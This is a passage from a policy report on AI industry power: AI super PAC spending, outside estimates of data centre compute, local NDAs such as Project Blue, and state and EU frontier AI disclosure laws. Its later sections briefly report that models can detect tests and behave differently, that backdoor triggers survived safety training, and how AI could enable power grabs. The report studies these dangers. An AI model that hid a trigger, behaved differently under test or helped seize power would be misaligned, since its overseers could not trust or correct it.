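Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him because of his AI bill. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from FEC records that the two AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

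Well before they voted, New Yorkers could find out who was attacking Bores. Leading the Future had stated its reasons, its FEC reports listed its main donors, and newspapers covered the fight. In June, the campaign group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that used FEC filings to show which candidates the largest AI super PAC was supporting and opposing, according to Common Dreams.

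The public would have had more trouble finding out who was helping Bores than who was opposing him. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Any of the $15 million that passed through Public First Action could have come from donors the public can't identify. AI Money Watch concentrated on Leading the Future, so its users could have concluded that all the AI money was spent against Bores, although most of it supported him.

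Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though his allies outspent his opponents and voters could easily look up those opponents' donors. The result doesn't show whether the attacks defeated him or whether disclosure made a difference. He might have lost by more if nobody had known who paid for the advertisements, or he might have lost without any AI money in the race. The audit lottery in Brazil let researchers separate such effects, but there is no comparable New York primary in which voters didn't know about the money.

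The contest may have affected the donors more. The networks spent much less directly on candidates in the general election, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. If they are right, disclosure probably contributed, because voters can't punish a candidate for accepting help from AI companies if they don't know about it. Leading the Future has given another reason, which is that money has more effect in primaries, where fewer voters know the candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the group intends to spend again in 2028.

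Leading the Future also had reason to want publicity. It named Bores as a target months before the vote, and a campaign against one legislator can frighten others only if they hear about it. A website that tracks the spending informs voters, but it also shows legislators how much might be spent against them if they write an AI bill.

### What the November results add

In South Carolina's Senate race, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. By then Democrats across the country were campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires, and Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".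 But Democrats also did well in many races for other reasons, so Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate.

Win rates are also an unreliable measure of influence. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, and 10 among the 17 Public First backed. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would probably have won without its support.

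The South Carolina race also shows a gap in disclosure timing. One of the committees, Building the Future, was new and entered the race in its final weeks. Super PACs must report large payments for advertisements within a day or two when an election is near, but their last regular report before the vote covers donations only up to mid-October. If someone donated after that, voters would not learn the donor's name until December.

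### Proposed reforms and the objections

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules and stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend unlimited money on elections, which would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress have introduced repeatedly, would require non-profits that spend on elections to name donors who give $10,000 or more. It would also make it harder to hide a donor by passing money through several groups.

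An obvious reform is to require lobbying reports to state the company's position on each bill. Colorado already requires lobbyists to state whether they support, oppose or are monitoring a bill. The form could also include an option for seeking amendments, which would address the objection that companies often want to change a bill rather than pass or defeat it.

Opponents of donor disclosure argue that people who support unpopular causes may face threats or lose their jobs. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1958, when it stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had been attacked and fired. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. An engineer at an AI company who donates to a group that wants to restrict her employer might have similar fears.

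The objection is much weaker for the largest gifts. If the engineer gave $300 to a super PAC, its FEC report would already list her name and employer, because the reporting threshold is $200. If she gave the same amount to a non-profit, the DISCLOSE Act would leave her anonymous, but it would publicly identify a company that gave $20 million for election spending. The Supreme Court has also treated elections differently from charity. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed companies to spend unlimited sums on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules because voters have an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate.

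Deciding which advertisements should count as election spending is harder. A narrow definition would miss advertisements like the one praising Gottheimer, but a broad one could make a group disclose its donors because it criticised a senator's vote on an AI bill shortly before an election. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed earlier versions of the DISCLOSE Act partly for this reason. A high donation threshold protects small donors under either definition, but not wealthy donors with good reason to fear reprisals. Courts already exempt groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats or harassment, and a new law could keep that exemption.

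Spending limits raise a stronger free-speech objection than disclosure because they would restrict how much people can pay for political messages. They would have restricted both Public First's spending for Bores and Leading the Future's spending against him.

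## Measuring data centres and chips from outside

A data centre that needs as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, even if the company keeps its contracts private. The chips inside are a source of power over AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Whoever owns that many chips can also decide who else may rent them. The chips give off a lot of heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

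Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. It relies on what is visible from outside and on what companies and local authorities publish, because it has no authority to enter buildings or demand documents.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) explains how its researchers find and measure data centres. They usually first learn of a site from the news or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found to an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units and backup generators, and an electrical substation. A series of images shows when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install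 the equipment.

Local permits fill some of the gaps. Backup generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name. Backup capacity often roughly matches the site's peak power demand, but many of the largest AI sites now have much less.

The researchers also estimate power from the cooling equipment. They used the specifications of hundreds of products to model how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two large fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat. The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit for the building, gives almost the same figure.

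Some of that heat comes from sources other than computers. Epoch assumes that a Google site needs at most 1.2 times its IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. The Omaha building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 MW (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210 MW.

At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling equipment for another in an image and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they realised was far too high. Where other figures were available, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of them, but this is a weak test because the researchers had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

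### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the IT power of a site in Texas at 824 MW. Converting this into a number of chips requires the power per chip, which can be calculated from figures in SpaceX's share prospectus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes the prospectus as giving about 210 MW for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors. Epoch takes this figure to cover only the servers, and adds 14 per cent for the other computing equipment.

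Server power per chip: 210 MW ÷ 110,000 ≈ 1.91 kilowatts

IT power per chip: 1.91 × 1.14 ≈ 2.18 kilowatts

Chips at Abilene: 824 MW ÷ 2.18 kilowatts ≈ 380,000

Epoch estimates that the first of Abilene's eight buildings holds 50,000 chips, so the whole site would hold 400,000. The two results are close, although they are based on different companies' figures.

Abilene is easier to assess than most sites because the companies involved have announced the type of chip and much of the power capacity. The next table shows how the estimate would change if researchers knew less. Its last row assumes the site might use Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which need only about 0.8 kilowatts each.

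| What researchers know | IT power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chip type | 824 MW | 380,000 |
| Chip type, and power to within a factor of 1.4 | 589–1,154 MW | 270,000–530,000 |
| Power to within a factor of 1.4, but not chip type | 589–1,154 MW | 270,000–1,450,000 |

A twofold range has become a more than fivefold range in chip counts. Chip counts exaggerate the problem, though, because a Trainium2 performs far fewer operations per second than a GB200. Epoch therefore uses this measure to convert all chips to H100 equivalents. It counts a GB200 as about 2.5 H100s and a Trainium2 as about 0.6, which reduces the widest range to about threefold.

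Opening dates are another source of error. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them. Based on how long earlier buildings had taken, Epoch assumed that the other two opened by November. A quarter of Abilene's 824 MW depends on this assumption.

### The largest sites

This order is from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as it stood on 6 November. The computing figures come from Epoch's pages on each data centre.

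| Data centre | IT power | H100 equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |

New Carlisle has the most power of the three but the least computing capacity, because it uses Trainium2 chips. Its lead on power is doubtful because it depends on the site's two newest buildings, without which New Carlisle would have 910 MW and rank second. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the site has no external cooling equipment, so the cooling model can't be used there. Epoch instead dated the two buildings with a rule of thumb that a building opens five months after its roof is complete, and added four months for unfinished equipment.

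The order of these sites therefore means little, but each has more capacity than the roughly 800 MW that San Diego draws on average. Microsoft's Fairwater should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

### Shares of the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's list of data centres covers only about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. To estimate who owns the rest, Epoch uses chip makers' sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, roughly a quarter of the world's supply, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

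The companies that use the compute are a different group. The table gives Epoch's estimates for December 2025, with 90 per cent confidence intervals. The last column shows each estimate as a share of a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, taken from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used | Interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
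| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

Epoch puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent, probably because it counts only compute in operation, and many chips are not yet installed. Either way, the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs other companies' models, advertising systems and much else.

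The interval for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI's is narrower because the company has published its total power use, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

### Owners, tenants and control

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so an index of power that counted only chips owned would give them almost nothing, and one that counted only chips used would miss the power of the companies they rent from. Crusoe developed the Abilene site, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there, and that Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe for the land next door. The construction site would have looked the same in satellite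 images whichever company was going to use it.

Researchers often can't identify a data centre's tenant. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) lists Anthropic as the user of the Mississippi site but labels this "speculative".

Knowing who rents a data centre still doesn't settle who controls it. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found the terms of Anthropic's deal for the two Colossus sites in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can choose what to run on the chips, but SpaceX, a competitor, can take them back. No image or building permit would have revealed that clause, and SpaceX might never have published it if the company had stayed private.

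### Secrecy agreements with local governments

Satellite images are of little use to people deciding whether to allow a data centre, because there is nothing to photograph until after the decision. Before then, the developer and a few local officials hold the facts, and the officials have often signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia local governments he surveyed, according to the Sun-Gazette (2026). Reporters in Louisiana used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

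Code names and shell companies hide the client further. WPR reports that the city development agency in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, signed its agreement with an unknown company called Balloonist, but the client was Meta.

These agreements can require a council's own staff to withhold the company's name from it. In Bovens's terms, the council is then a forum that can't question the actor.

Opposition to data centres and the secrecy around them has grown. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Before Breaking Ground* describes a rising number of local moratoria, which pause new projects while officials write rules. The AI Now Institute's undated guide *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* says legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have proposed banning such NDAs, but none of the bills had passed when the guide was written.

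### Project Blue in Tucson

In 2023 the procurement director of Pima County, Arizona, signed an NDA about Project Blue, a possible data centre outside Tucson. According to Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025), the county promised to keep the name of Amazon's cloud business secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. If anyone requested the records, the county had to give the company ten days' notice so the company could ask a court to block their release. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met the project's leaders in 2023 to promote the city, but told Arizona Luminaria (2025) she hadn't known they were planning a data centre.

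On 17 June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone 290 acres of public land and sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Their chair, Rex Scott, voted in favour. He later told Arizona Luminaria that he had no second thoughts, but that all five supervisors wished they had had more information. Matt Heinz, who also voted in favour, said he didn't accept that an NDA could bind him when he had neither signed it nor known about it.

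Arizona Luminaria requested the county's records in July and received a one-page memo naming Amazon. The county administrator said her office should have blacked out the name. The public learned who the client was through this mistake, a month after the county's vote.

The sale depended on Tucson annexing the land, which would have given the site city water. In July the city published the expected water use and other details on a page called City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, where the city manager admitted that the NDA had left a "communication void". On 6 August the council voted unanimously against going ahead. The Arizona Daily Star reported that secrecy contributed to the decision. Amazon's name probably mattered less than water and electricity, since several council members opposed the project regardless of who was behind it.

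After the refusal, Beale switched the project from water cooling to air cooling, and Amazon withdrew, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The supervisors then approved a new agreement by 3–2. Tucson Spotlight's *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote* reports that residents were still complaining about secrecy about who would eventually use the data centre. Construction began in 2026.

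Residents did get a plan that needs far less water. Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* reports Beale's estimate of 17 to 22 acre-feet a year. The original plan, which included a second site, needed about 1,910. But the new plan uses groundwater, while the city had intended to supply mostly treated wastewater.

In September 2025 the supervisors began requiring the county to name the companies behind a project before any vote. According to Heinz, it must do so at least 90 days ahead. The county can't name a client that a developer hasn't yet signed, and by then Beale was saying that no other company was behind Project Blue. A year later the Star needed another records request to learn about a data centre code-named Project Gravel, and the documents it received didn't name an operator. Arizona Daily Star's *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita*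 suggests that work on Project Gravel began before the rule changed.

### Do companies need the secrecy?

Tucson explains on its page that companies want to hide their plans from competitors and avoid raising hopes in places they may not choose. It also says that a government that refuses to sign a non-disclosure agreement may lose the jobs to another. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) adds that anonymity can get a developer cheaper land and larger subsidies, and lets it play one location off against another.

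Hiding its name makes sense for a company buying land, because a farmer who learns that the buyer is Amazon will ask for more. But in Pima County the public owned the land, so any discount Amazon gained by hiding its name would have come from taxpayers.

Competition is a good reason for secrecy while a company is looking for land and power, but a poor one once construction starts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centre activity that draws on satellite images. Large AI sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a five-year NDA may keep residents uninformed long after competitors have worked out what is going on.

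Security justifies withholding floor plans and the routes of power and network cables, since these could help a saboteur, but it doesn't justify withholding the client's name or the demand for water, least of all from the officials who have to vote. The companies themselves often announce where their largest sites are.

Some places don't use NDAs. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), Jim Willox, who chairs a county commission in Wyoming, says that nobody has ever asked him to sign one and that companies accept the state's open-records laws.

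SpaceX's proposal in Cochise County, also in Arizona, is a current test of how a project fares when the company behind it is named. SpaceX applied on 30 October 2026 as Tombstone Resources LLC, for a campus that would need 6 gigawatts, but identified itself before a public meeting on 4 November. Over 1,000 people had signed a petition against the project before the meeting, and county commissioners are due to vote on 9 December. KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026) explains that the county requires developers to submit plans for water, utilities and fire protection, and lists new applications on a website.

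Even so, dozens of residents said they had known about the project for less than a week, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*. SpaceX also revealed its name only after choosing the site, so the vote won't show whether the company needed secrecy while negotiating for land.

### Official reporting in Europe and the United States

The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report yearly figures, including energy and water use, to a European database. But the 2024 regulation that set up the database treats each site's figures as commercially confidential, and the European Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU. These totals help governments plan their electricity grids, but residents can't use them to find out how much water a local data centre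 uses, and researchers can't use them to check an estimate for a single site.

In the United States, outsiders can often learn more about a particular site because local authorities put permits online, though what they publish varies by area. Neither a European report nor an American air-quality permit has to name the AI company renting the machines.

Permits also depend on regulators enforcing them. KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that Mississippi let SpaceX run gas turbines for its Memphis data centres for a year without permits. The state's environmental regulator had put the number of turbines at 46, but Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from May 2026. SpaceX may have added some between the two counts. The NAACP sued on behalf of nearby residents and asked a court to shut the turbines down, and SpaceX replied that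 its data centres couldn't function without them.

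## What disclosure laws require of frontier AI developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require the developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about how they decide whether a new model is safe to release. Satellite images and building permits can show roughly how many chips a company has, but not how it makes that decision.

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, when he asked a group of academics for advice. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to implement their recommendations with a "very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a narrower version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in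 July 2026. The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024.

### The four laws compared

The state laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Performing that many takes about a month on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The state columns below follow the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU column includes the Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

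| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for the riskiest, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
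| What goes only to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same; also a list of large owners, which may or may not become public | Same as New York | Technical documentation; serious incidents; under the Code, full safety framework and model reports |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, including in the audit report | Trade secrets and sensitive security details |
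| Who checks | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | A state office oversees the law; the attorney general can sue | An independent auditor; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
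| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Owner lists January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

A safety framework is the developer's own account of how it will find and reduce catastrophic risks. Under SB 53 it must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it protects its models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds. California can fine a company for not following its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

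The state fines are small for companies of this size. New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. An EU fine on Anthropic in 2026 could reach about $138 million, or 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

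SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. Because the law defines large developers by their revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could not be fined.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell which companies the laws cover, because none of the three states makes developers publish how much computing power they used. New York and Illinois will at least publish the names of large developers that have registered.

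### Checking OpenAI's report against its own rules

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company had already published its Preparedness Framework, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards for each. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each release, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

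SB 53 lets a company use its model card, which OpenAI calls a system card, as its model report. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the two documents and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. By its reading, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a High model, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts' judgment showed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

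Readers could therefore learn the model's rating, which rule might apply to it and why the company thought the rule didn't apply, but they had to trust the experts' judgment. SB 53 also does not require developers to state in a model report which employees used the model before its release or what they used it for.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, and his office would not tell *Fortune* whether it was investigating. But the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a rule only because the framework was public.

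### The case for verification

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), several of whom also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at Newsom's request. They found that AI companies had no settled norms for what to publish, and that the public knew too little about training data, safety practices, testing before release and effects afterwards. They concluded that governments should require disclosure and also have the companies' safety claims independently verified.

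Bommasani and colleagues recommend outside evaluations and legal protection for whistleblowers and the researchers who carry out those evaluations, so that some of the information comes from people the company doesn't control. They call this "trust but verify", and support it with examples from consumer products and energy. Tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products were harmful while the public was still arguing about it. A law that only required such a company to describe its products' risks would have relied on the party with the strongest reason to play them down.

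SB 53 requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers but leaves outside evaluation optional. A large developer must report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and it can comply by truthfully reporting that none were. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

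Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as moving from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work. The process has four steps:

1. Each year from 2028, a large developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
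2. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take notes.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explains any serious departures, and assesses its internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.
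4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Auditors will see far more than the public can, but they check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

State officials may see no more than the public does. The Act gives them a redacted copy of the audit report. It exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, which implies that they might sometimes get one. But it gives them no clear right to demand one.

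### Auditors and evaluators that companies have promised

Two promises made in September 2026 could bring outsiders into AI companies sooner than the Illinois law will. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

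On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

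It is unclear whether the public will see any of the findings. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as they happen, which a yearly auditor can't do, but might need the company's permission to publish anything. An evaluator who can lose access over an unwelcome finding is also in a weak position. The promises would be worth more if the companies gave evaluators a right to publish, with narrow redactions, and had to explain publicly why they ended an evaluator's access.

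SB 53 gives the promises a little legal force. It forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could be fined for claiming that an auditor had approved its safeguards when none had. But a company that made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind would probably not have broken this rule.

### How current arrangements score

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory. Legitimacy requires those in charge to justify decisions in terms people could reasonably accept. Accountability follows Bovens's three conditions. Corrigibility means outsiders can correct or stop an AI system, and non-domination means the people it affects can challenge decisions about it. Subsidiarity puts decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience is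 the ability to cope when one part fails.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
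| Nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

Rost argues that disclosure works less well as AI systems become more capable. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, does no better than untrained volunteers. Its method is a trade secret, but if a court forced the owner to publish it, a statistician could judge it. Frontier models, however, can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so an honest and complete test report could still mislead its readers. An auditor who checks only whether the company ran the promised tests would not catch this.

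These scores are one researcher's judgments of six cases, and Rost offers them as hypotheses. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, so either capability or weak institutions could explain the low scores. The UK institute scores badly on corrigibility because companies can withdraw their cooperation at any time, which would be a problem even if their models were simple.

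Two of Rost's ratings also need qualifying for the developers these laws cover. Rost writes that no outside body can impose consequences under the voluntary commitments, and describes SB 53 as a law about reporting. But SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which turns part of a voluntary commitment into a legal one. Rost marks down the EU Act partly because many member states were slow to appoint national authorities. This delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises them itself.

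### What the laws reveal about power

The state laws deal mainly with catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

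Many uses of power fall outside this definition. Suppose Halden's chief executive keeps the company's best model for himself and uses it to plan the takeover of two rivals and write a bill that Congress later passes. Nobody dies, he breaks no law, and the model does what he tells it to. Halden would not have to mention any of this in its framework. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful federal surveillance program built on Halden's model.

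The required disclosures still reveal a few things about power incidentally. Frameworks must describe internal governance, and OpenAI's named the people who decide on a release. The EU's training-data summary must list the websites that supplied the most material, but a developer that licensed data does not have to name every supplier.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register and say who owns them. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, and anyone who held that much in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50 per cent or more. If OpenAI is still private when the rule takes effect in January 2027, it would have to name its foundation and Microsoft, assuming each still owns at least 5 per cent. Anthropic might not have to name anyone. Its founders control about 60 per cent of general votes but own only a tenth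 of the company, and neither law makes clear whether votes alone count as an ownership interest.

It is also unclear whether the public will see these owner lists. Both states will publish the names of registered developers, but not the contact details in their filings. They may publish other parts of the filings too, since a plan to publish only names would hardly require excluding contact details. Neither law exempts the owner lists from public records requests, so a reporter could ask for one, though the company might claim that it is a trade secret.

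### What proposals against concentrated power would add

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws on a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take control of an economy, an army or a government. Its proposals would require information that current laws mostly let developers keep private.

| What proposals would examine | Closest existing duty |
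|---|---|
| Who inside a company may use its strongest models, and for what | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| What instructions the models follow | Publish intended uses and general restrictions; under the EU Code, give the AI Office a specification of the model's behaviour |
| Whether a model is secretly loyal to one person or group | No specific duty |
| Whether military models have safeguards against use in a coup | None; SB 53 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract |

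Internal use of AI models matters because a company's staff may have a stronger model than anyone outside. They may also have a "helpful-only" version without the refusals built into the public product. 80,000 Hours wants companies to restrict access to such versions and monitor how staff use them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. But the summary covers only catastrophic risk, and the law exempts it from public records requests. California's constitution gives the public a right to see official documents, so legislators had to justify the exemption. They wrote that publication could threaten public safety.

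A confidential summary may be enough if the danger comes from a company. It works less well if the danger comes from the government that receives it, and two of the three scenarios in *AI-enabled power grabs* involve political or military leaders. A published report could avoid this problem without describing any particular project. It could cover how many people can use a helpful-only model, who approves their access, and whether someone outside their chain of command reviews how they use it.

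Some companies already publish the instructions they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Publication lets outsiders object to rules that favour the company or its owners, but it can't show that the models follow the instructions. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that secret loyalties may be possible. It wants models to be inspected for them, though researchers would first have to develop reliable methods.

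### The developers' objections

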